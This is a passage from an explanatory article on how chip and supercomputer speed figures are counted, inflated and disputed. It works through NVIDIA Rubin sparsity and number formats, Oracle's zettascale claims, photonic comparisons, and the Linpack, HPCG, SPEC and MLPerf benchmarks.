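### "In the mind of the beholder"

A measure based on surprise depends on who is watching. Moravec gave the example of a flashing counter, which only a young child might find informative. He concluded that the amount of computing a device does is "in the mind of the beholder."

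A real computer would also have zero compute power for someone who knew its program, the contents of its memory and all its future inputs, because that person could in principle predict every state. Moravec's figure for the PDP-10 is for an observer who knows nothing about the program. He estimated that programs written in a high-level language lowered the figure by a factor of ten, partly because compilers, which translate such programs into instructions, produce stereotyped sequences.

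This is a problem because people often use computers to find out things that are already certain. A computer calculating the digits of π follows a course as fixed as the counter's, but nobody can name the next new digit without doing a great deal of work. Entropy depends only on whether the observer has enough information to predict the result, not on how long the prediction would take. The equivalent rating does better here because it measures how much work the prediction takes.

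Hawkins and Vuduc's capacity assumes the most favourable inputs, so it doesn't depend on an observer and gives the adder chip full credit. Their figure for a running program does depend on one, because somebody has to decide how likely each input was. If a company runs the same payroll twice, the accountant learns nothing new from the second run, but a stranger measuring the chip would probably give both runs the same score.

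Bits per second are still a better unit than operations per second for comparing a 4-bit chip with a 64-bit one, or an exact circuit with a noisy one, but they don't measure usefulness because the idea comes from communication theory. Shannon wrote that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem", and Hawkins and Vuduc extend this to computing. Ignoring meaning makes sense for a telephone company, whose customers only want their messages to arrive unchanged. But people buy computers to change what they put in, and many useful changes destroy information. A list of a million random 32-bit numbers holds 32 million bits. Sorting it erases the original order, which accounts for $\log_2(10^6!)$, or 18.5 million bits. The sorted list holds only 13.5 million bits, so sorting would score less than half as high as copying the list.

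## How vendors' speed claims are inflated and disputed

Chip makers advertise operations per second, not information rates or equivalent ratings. Most of their figures are true, but a company can still make a chip look many times faster than its customers will find it by choosing which number format to use, what to count and what to compare the chip with.

### MIPS ratings and Bailey's twelve ways

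The practice is older than GPUs. In the 1980s computer makers advertised speeds in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. Since instructions differed so much between machines, many makers rated theirs relative to the VAX-11/780, a popular 1977 minicomputer that was treated as a one-MIPS machine. It executed only about half a million instructions per second, so these ratings didn't measure instructions per second, and they varied with the program the maker chose to time. Engineers played on the acronym to criticize the ratings as a "meaningless indication of processor speed".

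David Bailey, a computer scientist at NASA, studied parallel computers, which split a job among many processors. His *Twelve Ways to Fool the Masses* (1991) gave mock advice to colleagues with disappointing results. They should quote 32-bit speeds without saying they were 32-bit, and compare them with other people's 64-bit speeds. If they only had a small machine, they should project its results to a full-sized one. If they had to compare running times, they should pick an obsolete computer and announce that they were "100 times faster than a VAX 11/780". To raise an operation count, they could insert "a few dummy loops that do nothing".

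Some readers took the list as an attack on computer makers. Bailey (2009), in *Misleading Performance Claims in Parallel Computations*, replied that he had mainly meant scientists, and gave examples from peer-reviewed papers. A graph in one paper made a parallel computer seem to beat a conventional supercomputer at almost every problem size, though in the underlying data the conventional machine won at five of the six sizes and was 31 times faster at the smallest. It lost only at the largest size, where its time was estimated instead of measured, and its program had not been optimised.

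Bailey accepted 32-bit figures if the author labeled them as such and explained why that was precise enough. For operation counts, he proposed crediting every machine with only the operations that the best ordinary program would need. The GRAPE-5 team had applied much the same rule in 1999, when they cut their own machine's rating by a factor of six.

### From 50 petaFLOP/s to 1.6

NVIDIA's newest AI chip is called Rubin. Its headline figure, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference*, is 50 petaFLOP/s for inference, which means running a finished model. NVIDIA explains in a footnote that this is a "sparse specification", so it includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips. A dense figure includes only operations that the chip carries out. The rest of NVIDIA's table shows how quickly the number shrinks:

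| What the figure describes | One Rubin GPU (PFLOP/s) | Share of headline |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit numbers, with sparsity | 50 | 100% |
| 4-bit numbers, dense | 35 | 70% |
| 8-bit numbers, dense | 17.5 | 35% |
| 16-bit numbers, dense | 4 | 8% |
| 16-bit numbers, sustained at 40% utilization | 1.6 | 3% |

The total reduction is a factor of 31. The last row is an assumption, not a measurement of Rubin. Large training runs typically sustain 30 to 50 percent of the 16-bit peak, which would put the factor between 25 and 42. Supercomputers usually sustain a higher percentage of their peak on Linpack, a program that suits them well. Results in AIwire's *AI Exascale* (2024) work out to 70 percent of peak for Frontier and 51 percent for Aurora, both American machines.

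Power limits cause some of the loss by slowing the clock. According to Verda, which rents out GPUs, part of the practical gain from NVIDIA's B200 to its GB300 came from raising the power limit from 1 to 1.4 kilowatts.

The largest single drop in speed is from 8-bit to 16-bit numbers. The width doubles, but the rate falls by a factor of 4.4 because NVIDIA devoted its transistors to the narrow formats. Scientists who need 64-bit numbers get 0.033 PFLOP/s, about 1/1,500 of the headline figure.

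### Multiplications that never happen

A neural network multiplies each input by a number called a weight and adds up the products. Structured sparsity shortens this sum by a fixed pattern: in every group of four weights, at least two must be zero. If the weights are 0.9, −0.1, 0.4 and 0.05, the software keeps 0.9 and 0.4 and sets the two smallest to zero. With inputs of 2, 3, 1 and 4, the full sum is 2.1 and the shortened one is 2.2. The chip stores only the remaining weights and their positions, and does two multiply-accumulates instead of four. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have supported sparse arithmetic since 2020, according to Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*

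The sparse figure includes eight operations, although the two multiply-accumulates amount to only four. In a footnote to the data sheet for its DGX B300 computer, NVIDIA tells readers to halve some figures to get the dense rate. By contrast, as Hawkins and Vuduc point out, the supercomputer benchmark HPCG credits only operations on nonzero numbers.

If vendors can count skipped operations, the speeds they claim have no natural limit. The vendor of a chip that skipped 99 of every 100 additions could claim a hundred times its real rate. The adder chip's vendor could do the same if enough of the chip's inputs were zeros.

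NVIDIA's defence is that skipping values close to zero, as Rubin does, hardly changes a model's answers. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports the company's talk at a chip designers' conference. NVIDIA said that most models need no changes or retraining, and an operator turns the skipping on with a single setting. NVIDIA showed benchmark results in which sparse models scored close to dense ones, and two nearly identical pictures from an image generator. ServeTheHome called the pictures "just one handpicked data point", but the benchmark results are better evidence.

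If the answers are equally good, the customer does get them sooner. The 50 petaFLOP/s is then an equivalent rating, meaning the speed that a chip without this shortcut would need to finish the same job in the same time. NVIDIA could legitimately claim that speed if it described it this way and named the job, but as a count of operations the figure is 15 petaFLOP/s too high.

### Five times faster than what?

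When NVIDIA launched Rubin in January 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reported that its inference performance was five times that of the previous generation, Blackwell. SiliconANGLE (2026) gave the two figures as 50 and 10 petaflops. But NVIDIA lists 10 as Blackwell's dense rate, and 20 as its rate with sparsity. The ratio depends heavily on which rates are compared:

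| Basis of comparison | Blackwell GB200 (PFLOP/s) | Rubin (PFLOP/s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, Blackwell dense, Rubin with sparsity | 10 | 50 | 5 |
| 4-bit, both dense | 10 | 35 | 3.5 |
| 4-bit, both with sparsity | 20 | 50 | 2.5 |
| 16-bit, both dense | 2.5 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 64-bit | 0.040 | 0.033 | 0.8 |

NVIDIA could argue that the first row is fair, because NVIDIA says Rubin's sparsity is more general than the earlier kind and works without changing the model. The row might be fair for a company running chatbots. But for a company training a model in 16-bit numbers, the new chip has 1.6 times the old chip's peak, and for a climate scientist the new chip is worse than the old one.

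Mixing number formats also distorts long-term trends. Huang's law, named after NVIDIA's chief executive, is the claim that GPUs for AI improve at a spectacular rate. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that it compares 16-bit figures for old chips with 4-bit figures for new ones, which gives nearly twice the rate of progress they find. On dense 16-bit arithmetic alone, the peak speed of NVIDIA's best chips doubled every 1.43 years, and on 64-bit arithmetic every 2.05 to 3.79 years. The gain from narrower numbers can't continue for long, since designers can halve four bits only twice more, to one bit.

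NVIDIA claims that its GB300 system increases the output of an "AI factory" by up to 50 times over the H100 generation. It gets this number by multiplying a tenfold gain in the speed at which each user receives text by a fivefold gain in the amount of text produced per megawatt. A data centre with a fixed power supply would therefore produce only five times as much text. According to the small print, the new system used 4-bit numbers and the old one 8-bit numbers, the two ran different serving software, and the performance is "projected".

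### Zettascale on paper

Supercomputer specialists call a machine exascale if it has sustained 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic. Zettascale would be a thousand times faster, and the top machine on the TOP500 list has reached only 0.2 percent of zettascale speed.

In September 2024, the cloud company Oracle announced what it called the world's first zettascale computing cluster. Oracle (2024) promised up to 131,072 Blackwell GPUs with a peak of 2.4 zettaFLOP/s, and was already taking orders, although the GPUs were not due until the following year. It did not state a number format, but anyone can work it out by division:

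$$\frac{2.4 \times 10^{21}}{131{,}072} \approx 1.83 \times 10^{16}\ \text{FLOP/s per GPU}.$$

Oracle's 2.4 zettaFLOP/s total works out to a rate per GPU close to Blackwell's 4-bit rate with sparsity, and nearly twice its dense rate. The H100 clusters in the same announcement come to about 4 PFLOP/s per GPU, which matches that chip's 8-bit rate with sparsity. Oracle therefore listed 4-bit and 8-bit totals together without labelling either. NVIDIA, which made the GPUs, did describe the 2.4 zettaFLOP/s as "peak AI compute".

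A year later Oracle (2025) announced Zettascale10, with up to 800,000 GPUs and a peak of 16 zettaFLOP/s, for delivery in the second half of 2026. It again gave no number format. heise online's *Zettascale10* explained that Oracle had added up the GPUs' 4-bit rates of 20 PFLOP/s each. Oracle promised ten times the zettaFLOP/s in its headline, but 16 is only 6.7 times the 2.4 it had announced before. Oracle ended the press release with a legal notice that its contents "should not be relied upon in making purchasing decisions".

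The 4-bit total is almost useless for estimating the cluster's 64-bit speed. NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 systems both offer 20 PFLOP/s per GPU in 4-bit numbers with sparsity, but in 64-bit numbers a GPU reaches 40 TFLOP/s in the GB200 and only 1.4 in the GB300. Oracle's 800,000 GPUs would therefore have a 64-bit peak of 32 exaFLOP/s in GB200 systems, about fifteen times LineShine's sustained rate, but only 1.1 exaFLOP/s in GB300 systems, about half that rate.

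Doug Eadline, who writes for the supercomputing publication HPCwire, criticized the first wave of these claims in AIwire. His main complaint was that vendors had not run anything on the machines, some of which did not exist yet. They had multiplied a number on a specification sheet by a number of GPUs. He applied the same method to the world's 7.2 billion smartphones, at ten teraFLOP/s each, and called them a zettascale supercomputer, since they total 72 zettaFLOP/s. By this method, about 5,600 adder chips, in the version with one-bit adders, would match the 16 zetta-operations per second of Zettascale10 for perhaps a couple of million dollars.

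Eadline credited a single Blackwell GPU with a dense rate of 20 PFLOP/s, but NVIDIA lists that rate for a pair of them. He wanted anyone who uses the word exascale to name the hardware, program and number format behind a measured result, and to call any other figure a theoretical peak.

Adding up the computing power of unbuilt machines is also risky because their specifications change. Tom's Hardware reported in January that Rubin's memory would move 22 trillion bytes per second. NVIDIA's page now lists 19.2 trillion, but the 4-bit rates haven't changed. A program therefore has to do about 2,600 operations per byte moved to reach the headline figure, up from about 2,300.

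Measuring would not settle everything, because it is unclear what to measure. In *ISC'25 recap*, Lockwood (2025) doubts that anyone will ever run Linpack on a zettascale system. He describes a proposal to reach zettascale by multiplying three gains: 10 to 20 times from faster hardware, 2 to 8 times from narrower number formats, and 10 to 25 times from AI models that replace parts of a simulation. Together they give a factor of 200 to 4,000. The machine's scientific results would match those of a machine that did 10²¹ operations per second, though it would do fewer operations itself. Lockwood finds this more realistic than the alternative he had heard, but he notes that the gain from AI models would vary by field, so no simple ranking could include it.

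### The case for small numbers

Chip makers can reply that the 64-bit figure is irrelevant because AI models use low-precision numbers. Before running a finished model, developers often convert its weights to 8 or 4 bits, a step called quantization. Eadline accepts that many models behave the same afterwards. Lower precision also reduces memory traffic, which often limits a chip's speed. NVIDIA even gives Rubin's dense 4-bit figure as a training rate.

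This is a good defence of the 4-bit format. If a model works in that format, the two middle steps of the Rubin calculation don't apply. At the same assumed 40 percent utilization, the chip would sustain 14 PFLOP/s, and the total reduction would be a factor of 3.6 instead of 31.

But even a 4-bit model does some of its work in wider numbers, such as softmax, the step that turns a list of scores into proportions. Softmax needs many exponentials, which Rubin calculates in 32-bit numbers only twice as fast as Blackwell does. Tom's Hardware notes that softmax can delay the work that follows it. If steps like this took a fifth of the time on Blackwell and ran twice as fast on Rubin, while everything else ran five times as fast, the whole job would run only 3.8 times as fast.

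The defence also does not justify leaving out the format or using a word that already meant something else. Bailey asked for a label and a reason why the precision is sufficient. NVIDIA's table has the label, and its talk offered some evidence for the reason, but Oracle's announcements had neither.

Some people on both sides would now rather measure something other than FLOP/s. *Ride the Wave, Build the Future* (2026), a paper on the future of scientific computing, argues that energy and data movement limit machines more than peak FLOP/s do, and proposes "joules per trusted solution" as the main measure. At the conference in 2026, NVIDIA also said that text produced per watt matters more than raw FLOP/s, but in the same talk it presented a 100-megawatt installation as a 2-zettaFLOP/s machine. NVIDIA's table lists 40,000 Rubin GPUs for this installation, which would give it a 64-bit peak of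 1.3 exaFLOP/s, less than LineShine sustains.

### Chips that compute with light

Photonic chips do arithmetic with light. The brightness of a beam represents an input, and an element that lets part of the light through multiplies that input by a weight. A detector that collects several beams adds the products. This is analog computing, which represents numbers by a continuous quantity instead of bits, so every result carries some noise. People often claim that such hardware beats GPUs by a factor of a hundred or more, but the choice of GPU figure used for comparison can account for nearly all of the difference.

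*Seamless optical cloud computing across edge-metro network for generative AI* reports that an optical unit needs 0.1186 watts to perform a trillion operations per second, while NVIDIA's H200 needs 20.6 watts, 174 times as much. The H200 can draw 700 watts, so the 20.6-watt figure implies only 34 trillion operations per second. That is the chip's ordinary rate for 64-bit arithmetic, which hardly anyone would use for a neural network.

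*High-clockrate free-space optical in-memory computing*, another optics paper, puts the H100 at about 5 trillion operations per second per watt. The H100 has the same arithmetic rates as the H200. On that figure the GPU needs 0.2 watts per trillion operations per second, and the optical unit's advantage shrinks to a factor of 1.7. Even that overstates the advantage, because the optical unit's 0.1186 watts cover only the part that computes and leave out the light sources, which are at the user's end of the cable. A review of the field, *What is next for LLMs?*, concludes that the best photonic systems are already orders of magnitude more efficient than electronic ones, but its table uses an NVIDIA GPU that does 0.63 trillion operations per second per watt, an eighth of the H100 figure.

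The paper that gives the H100 figure makes a more careful claim about its own device, which multiplies with an array of small lasers and a screen that dims their beams. It estimates that this system could do about 3 trillion operations per second per watt with suitable electronics, which it describes as similar to a modern GPU. The factor of 100 over the H100 belongs to a larger system, with 32 × 32 lasers and each beam split 32 × 32 ways, which "might" reach 500 trillion. This is the kind of projection to a full-sized machine that Bailey describes, although the paper presents it openly as one. Current devices can be very small. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a processor built into a standard rack unit, with nine inputs and three outputs, which can do 27 multiplications at a time,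 compared with 65,536 for the grid in Google's TPU.

Speed claims need the same scrutiny. *On-chip large-scale all-optical interconnect for ultra-low-latency deep neural network inference* reports a system nearly 149 times faster than a single GPU, with only 11.6% of the GPU's computing capacity. Five electronic chips with rewirable circuits do all the arithmetic, each calculating one layer of a small neural network, and an optical switch carries the data between them. In the test, the system removed noise from 1,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels in 105 microseconds.

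The two ratios reveal how little the GPU was doing. The five chips can't have done more arithmetic than their capacity allows, and the GPU took 149 times as long over the same job. Its utilization was therefore at most

$$\frac{0.116}{149} \approx 0.0008,$$

or less than a tenth of one percent. The GPU probably spent nearly all of its time starting tiny tasks and moving data. It was also a modest one, since the reported figures imply a capacity of about 17 TFLOP/s, while NVIDIA lists 130 for Rubin in 32-bit numbers.

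The speed advantage is still real for anyone who has to clean up tiny images within microseconds, and a GPU with more adders would not have matched it. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the optical switch and how much from wiring each layer into its own chip. A fairer comparison would have used the same five chips with electrical links between them.

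## Benchmarks that make the machine do a task

A benchmark result requires running a program, whereas a vendor can publish a peak rate or a zettascale total without running one. Every machine does the same task under the same published rules, and the result depends on how long the machine takes to finish. The government's 1889 test of Hollerith's tabulator worked this way. The tabulator took 5.5 hours, while the two rival methods took 44.5 and 55.5. Officials could see that it was about eight times as fast as the faster rival at the job they needed done, without having to decide what counted as an operation.

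The adder chip cannot run a benchmark like this. A machine has to load a program and data, follow the program's steps, move intermediate results to where they are needed next, and return a checkable answer. The chip has no circuits for any of this. A designer could add them, but they would take up the space of most of the adders, and the result would be an ordinary processor.

### High-Performance Linpack

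The TOP500 ranks supercomputers by their speed on High-Performance Linpack (HPL), a program that solves $n$ linear equations with $n$ unknowns. With two of each, the equations might be

$$2x + 5y = 16, \qquad 4x + 2y = 16.$$

The program finds the largest coefficient of $x$, the 4, and moves its equation to the top. This step, called partial pivoting, avoids dividing by small numbers, which would magnify rounding errors. The program then subtracts half of the top equation from the other one, which removes $x$ and leaves $4y = 8$. So $y$ is 2, and the top equation gives $x = 3$. On a supercomputer, HPL does the same with millions of equations.

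Removing the first unknown changes about $n^2$ coefficients, and each change takes one multiplication and one subtraction. Removing the next changes about $(n-1)^2$, and so on, so the total is

$$2\left(n^2 + (n-1)^2 + \dots + 1\right) \approx \tfrac{2}{3}n^3.$$

The rules of the TOP500 fix the count at this figure plus smaller terms that grow with $n^2$. HPL divides the count by the running time to get the score. *HPL rules and validation*, a guide for a student supercomputing contest, shows a sample run that solved 102,144 equations in 514.92 seconds:

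$$\frac{\tfrac{2}{3} \times 102{,}144^3}{514.92\ \text{s}} \approx 1.38 \times 10^{12}\ \text{FLOP/s}.$$

For a given $n$, the score is a running time expressed as a rate, because nobody counts the operations the hardware performs. Bailey's mock advice to insert dummy loops would therefore lower the score, since the loops would lengthen the run without changing the operation count used to calculate it.

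A program could still inflate its score by doing less work than the formula assumes. Strassen's method, for example, multiplies blocks of numbers with seven multiplications instead of the usual eight. The TOP500 bans it, along with solving the equations in low-precision numbers and then refining the answer. It also bans emulating floating-point arithmetic in software with integer arithmetic, which would disqualify an HPL run that used an outside controller and the adder chip's integer adders.

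HPL also checks the answer. If $A$ stands for the coefficients, $b$ for the right-hand sides and $x$ for the solution, the program calculates

$$\frac{\lVert Ax-b\rVert}{\epsilon\,\left(\lVert A\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert+\lVert b\rVert\right)n}.$$

The numerator is the largest mismatch when the solution is substituted back into the original equations. The denominator is roughly the mismatch that rounding could cause, where $\epsilon$ is the relative rounding error of a 64-bit number (about 10⁻¹⁶). The double bars measure how large the entries are. A run normally passes if the ratio is below 16, and the student example scored 0.002.

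Chips that do arithmetic quickly do well at this task. The coefficients fill $8n^2$ bytes, so HPL does $n/12$ operations for every byte it stores, or about 8,500 in the student example. The program can work through the matrix in blocks and use each number many times per fetch, so memory hardly slows it down. Doubling $n$ doubles the ratio, which is why testers usually choose the largest system of equations that fits in memory. Ten million equations would fill 800 trillion bytes, and LineShine would need about five minutes to solve them at its listed rate.

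Requiring a task excludes circuits that do nothing useful, but a chip that could only solve linear equations might still lead the TOP500. The organisers therefore disqualify any machine designed specifically for Linpack or built mainly to reach a high rank, and they list only systems that can solve a range of scientific problems. They also contact the sites of a random sample of systems to verify the entries. GRAPE and MDGRAPE-3 had the opposite problem, since they performed useful scientific calculations but could not run Linpack.

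The list also leaves out machines that nobody submits. James (2026), in *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*, reported that China had been absent from the list for years until LineShine joined it in June. Only 27 systems were new in November, the fewest since the list began in 1993. 翁 (2026), in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, explains that AI data centres are absorbing much of the new hardware. The 500 listed machines sustain a total of 19.57 exaFLOP/s, and LineShine accounts for 11 percent of that.

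### When memory sets the pace

A second benchmark, High-Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG), also solves a system of equations, but one in which nearly all the coefficients are zero. Such systems arise, for example, when a program simulates heat spreading through a block of metal. Each equation relates the temperature at one point to the temperatures at up to 26 neighbouring points, so it has at most 27 nonzero coefficients, even if the system has a billion unknowns.

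HPCG starts from a guess and improves it in repeated rounds, reading all the matrix's nonzero coefficients in each round. The matrix is far too large to keep close to the arithmetic units. Each coefficient takes eight bytes, plus typically four more to record its position, and the program uses it for one multiplication and one addition, which works out to one sixth of an operation per byte.

The same machines score very differently on the two benchmarks. The figures for LineShine and El Capitan come from the November list, as reported by Ma (2026) in *China’s LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks*. Those for Hangang, the highest new entry, come from 翁. The others come from TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), published in June. The ten leading systems have not changed since then, according to TOP500.

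| Machine | Country | Linpack (PFLOP/s) | HPCG (PFLOP/s) | Linpack ÷ HPCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | China | 2,198 | 22.0 | 100 |
| El Capitan | US | 1,809 | 17.4 | 104 |
| Frontier | US | 1,353 | 14.1 | 96 |
| Aurora | US | 1,012 | 5.6 | 180 |
| Fugaku | Japan | 442 | 16.0 | 28 |
| Hangang | South Korea | 343 | 4.3 | 80 |

El Capitan is four times as fast as Fugaku on Linpack, but only 9 percent faster on HPCG. Aurora has more than twice Fugaku's Linpack score but only about a third of its HPCG score. Fugaku dates from 2020 and has fallen to ninth on the TOP500, but it is still third on HPCG because its designers combined modest arithmetic speed with fast memory.

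The effect can even reverse the comparison between AMD's two chips. The older MI355X has nearly sixteen times the 64-bit peak of the MI455X, so it should be much faster on Linpack. But its memory moves 8 trillion bytes per second, which at HPCG's one sixth of an operation per byte allows only 1.3 TFLOP/s. The MI455X's memory allows 3.9 TFLOP/s, which is within its 64-bit peak of 5 TFLOP/s, so it should be nearly three times as fast on HPCG.

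HPCG is also an extreme case, and many programs fall between it and Linpack. A buyer who knows how many operations her program does per byte can judge which benchmark it more closely resembles. But she will often have only the Linpack score, because just over a quarter of TOP500 systems had an HPCG result in late 2025, according to the HPCG project.

### Double precision from narrow units

A third ranking, HPL-MxP, lets machines use a shortcut that the TOP500 bans. The machine solves the equations mostly with low-precision numbers, then refines the answer until it is about as accurate as a 64-bit solution. In June, El Capitan led with 16.7 exaFLOP/s, 9.2 times its ordinary Linpack score. LineShine, which has no GPUs, came fourth with only 3.6 times its Linpack score, according to TOP500.

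These scores cause little argument because they appear on a separate list. The dispute is about emulation, which uses narrow arithmetic units to do the 64-bit operations themselves. The usual method, the Ozaki scheme, works like long multiplication. To calculate 47 × 36 on a machine that multiplies only single digits, a person would split the numbers into 40 + 7 and 30 + 6 and add the four partial products. The Ozaki scheme splits the 53 significant bits of each 64-bit number into perhaps seven slices, multiplies pairs of slices on the narrow units and combines the results at full width. Seven slices per number give 49 pairs, but a program can skip pairs whose products are too small to affect the answer.

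Emulating one 64-bit multiplication with 49 8-bit ones can still be worthwhile, because Rubin's listed 8-bit rate is about 530 times its 64-bit rate. Emulation gives Rubin an equivalent rating of 200 TFLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic, according to TechBriefly (2026), six times the 33 TFLOP/s of its native circuits.

NVIDIA presents emulation as safe and optional. In a talk on the company's mathematical software, Bayraktar (2025) said that users have to switch it on and the software falls back to the native circuits when it cannot guarantee a correct result. NVIDIA's own version of HPL also uses native arithmetic by default, according to instructions quoted in *Nvidia and fp64?*, a thread on the company's developer forum. Emulated arithmetic may not follow every rule of the floating-point standard, but TechBriefly quotes Dan Ernst of NVIDIA as saying that the cases where those rules matter mostly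 don't come up in matrix multiplication.

AMD's main objection is that few programs benefit. Nicholas Malaya, an AMD engineer, estimated that emulation does little for 60 to 70 percent of scientific workloads, because most of their arithmetic is not matrix multiplication. The company also objects to the extra memory the method needs, according to *Ozaki scheme*, a page on Glenn Lockwood's website. Many scientific programs are already short of memory.

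Both companies have products to sell. Intersect360 Research's *Precision at Scale*, a white paper that AMD distributes, praises AMD for keeping native 64-bit support across its range of AI chips. AMD has kept it, but the MI455X has very little, and AMD has announced a separate model, the MI430X, for customers who need more. Ernst concedes that memory often limits real programs and that a higher FLOP/s figure is not always useful.

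The TOP500's ban mentions only emulation with integer arithmetic. NVIDIA has since reduced the 8-bit integer speed of its newest chips, so researchers have adapted the method to other circuits. Imamura (2026) describes a version that runs on 8-bit floating-point units, which a vendor could argue the ban doesn't cover. The better reading is that the rules still exclude it, because they also require the $\tfrac{2}{3}n^3$ operations to be double-precision. The organisers could remove the doubt by banning emulation on any kind of unit.

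An emulated run could pass HPL's accuracy check, so inaccuracy can't justify the ban on emulation. The organisers justify it by the need for comparable figures. The ban is sensible if readers use a Linpack score to judge how a machine will run other 64-bit programs. A sixfold gain from emulation would be irrelevant to a climate scientist whose program hardly multiplies matrices. However, Linpack itself is mostly matrix multiplication, so a high score from native hardware built for that purpose can mislead the same scientist in the same way.

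### Compilers that know the test

Linpack is a single small program. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an industry group, tries to avoid that weakness by timing a suite of programs on each processor and taking the geometric mean of the speeds relative to a reference machine. Its first suite, in 1989, had ten programs. One of them, matrix300, did little except multiply 300-by-300 matrices.

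Each such matrix takes up 720,000 bytes in 64-bit numbers, too many for the cache, the small fast memory beside the processor. A simple program therefore fetches the same numbers from main memory again and again. Compiler writers found that compilers could automatically rearrange the work into blocks that fit in the cache. With blocks of 30 × 30, for example, the program can use each number about 30 times per fetch. *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, a textbook supplement, shows the effect on an IBM Powerstation 550, where a new compiler sharply raised the scores for matrix300 and another matrix program, nasa7. The testers used special compiler settings for these two programs only.

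On some machines, matrix300 ran at least five times as fast after this treatment. In a geometric mean of ten programs, a fivefold gain on one raises the overall score by

$$5^{1/10} - 1 \approx 17\ \text{percent},$$

even if the other nine run no faster. Nobody had faked anything. Blocking gives correct answers, and it is one of the most useful techniques for any program that multiplies large matrices. But a buyer who wanted to compile code or simulate a circuit saw a processor that looked 17 percent faster and got none of the benefit.

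SPEC dropped matrix300 from its 1992 suite and later added baseline rules to limit specialised compiler tricks. Its current rules still require a "base" score, for which testers must compile all the programs in a suite with a common set of optimizations. Testers can also publish a score with settings chosen for each program, but only alongside the base score.

Using the same compiler settings for every program doesn't help if the compiler contains a trick for one of them. In early 2024, SPEC attached a notice to more than 2,000 results from its 2017 suite, according to ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization*, though Tom's Hardware put the number at over 2,600. The testers had used an Intel compiler that sped up xalancbmk, a program that converts documents from one format to another. SPEC ruled that the compiler's optimization used "a priori knowledge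 of the SPEC code and dataset" and had little use elsewhere.

The notice cites rule 1.4, which requires optimizations to help a wider class of programs than the benchmark. SPEC stopped publishing results that use this optimization. It kept the old results in its database for historical reference, with the notice attached, and did not recalculate them. The computer makers who submitted those results may not have known what the compiler was doing, but their customers had been comparing inflated scores.

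Blocking and the Intel optimization both raised a score by improving one program, but they differ in whether other programs also gain. SPEC tests for this difference in its 2026 suites. It calls an optimization a "benchmark special" if it is tuned so narrowly to a SPEC program that it wouldn't reasonably apply to independent, real-world code. Evidence of a special includes a compiler recognising a benchmark by its file name or containing part of the benchmark's source code. A vendor can defend an optimization by showing that it speeds up some independently written, real-world code by more than 1.75 percent, comparing the medians of ten runs with and without it.

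That bar is low, because an optimization that doubled the speed of a SPEC program would be easy to defend if it also made one other program 2 percent faster. SPEC has no independent auditors. It assumes that testers are honest, reviews results before publishing them, and requires enough detail for others to repeat the run. In the Intel case, that process caught the problem only after thousands of results had been published.

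### MLPerf: training to a target

The best-known benchmarks for AI chips are the MLPerf suites, run by the industry consortium MLCommons. In MLPerf Training, each system trains a given model on a given dataset until the model reaches a fixed level of quality. The result is the time this takes, so it doesn't include an operation count.

Timing how long a chip takes to train a model to a target quality avoids much of the trouble over number formats. Suppose a chip runs twice as fast with 4-bit numbers, but the coarser arithmetic makes the model need 30 percent more training steps. The chip then reaches the target only 2/1.3 ≈ 1.54 times as fast. If the model never reaches the target, the run doesn't count. Likewise, skipping multiplications to exploit sparsity improves the result only if the model still learns well enough without them.

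Training begins from random weights, so some runs finish faster than others by chance. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, submitters repeat each benchmark a set number of times, discard the fastest and slowest runs, and average the rest. Runs of 9.2, 10.0, 10.1, 10.4 and 11.9 minutes would give 10.2. If a model reaches the target in fewer passes through the data than the reference version does with the same settings, MLCommons adjusts the time to the expected number of passes. The results are still uncertain by roughly 5 percent, or 2.5 percent for image tests, so a 3 percent lead may be due to chance.

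Submitters can enter two divisions. In the closed division, everyone trains an equivalent of the reference model and may change only certain settings, so differences in results should come from the hardware and the software that drives it. The open division allows new ideas, including a different model or training method, as long as the model reaches the target. This makes comparisons between chips weaker. Before results are published, submitters review one another's code and records, and as competitors they have the expertise and motive to find violations.

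The latest round, MLPerf Training v6.1, came out on 16 November 2026. NVIDIA led every test, according to a post on its own blog, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026). The tests included language models, image generation, recommendation systems and reinforcement learning. *MLPerf Training v6.1* (Schilling, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's largest entry used 10,240 GPUs and that Google kept pace. Google (2026) published ten results, some on Ironwood, its seventh-generation TPU, and others on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips.

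In its first appearance, Rubin trained models up to twice as fast as Blackwell Ultra, the improved version of Blackwell, according to NVIDIA (2026). That is close to the ratio of their dense 4-bit peaks, which NVIDIA lists as 35 PFLOP/s for Rubin and 15 for Blackwell Ultra, a ratio of 2.3. The launch publicity gave a factor of five, but that figure was for inference and used the original Blackwell as its baseline. On MLPerf Endpoints, which tests finished models, NVIDIA also reported a gain of more than ten times in AI agents' work per watt. The training and Endpoints results are both correct, but they measure different things, so no single speed for Rubin could replace them.

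Benchmarks can also show that a chip with a higher peak figure is no faster on a given task. In 2025, AMD's MI325X matched NVIDIA's H200 at adapting an existing language model to a new task, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia’s Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark*, although AMD lists the MI325X's 16-bit peak as about a third higher than the H200's.

Comparisons like this are rarer than they should be because few chip makers take part. NVIDIA was the only company with results on every test in November, so it may have won some of them against little competition. After the previous round, in June, Mujtaba wrote in *NVIDIA Blackwell Sweeps Every MLPerf 6.0 Benchmark With No Competition In Sight* that NVIDIA's rivals had gone into hiding.

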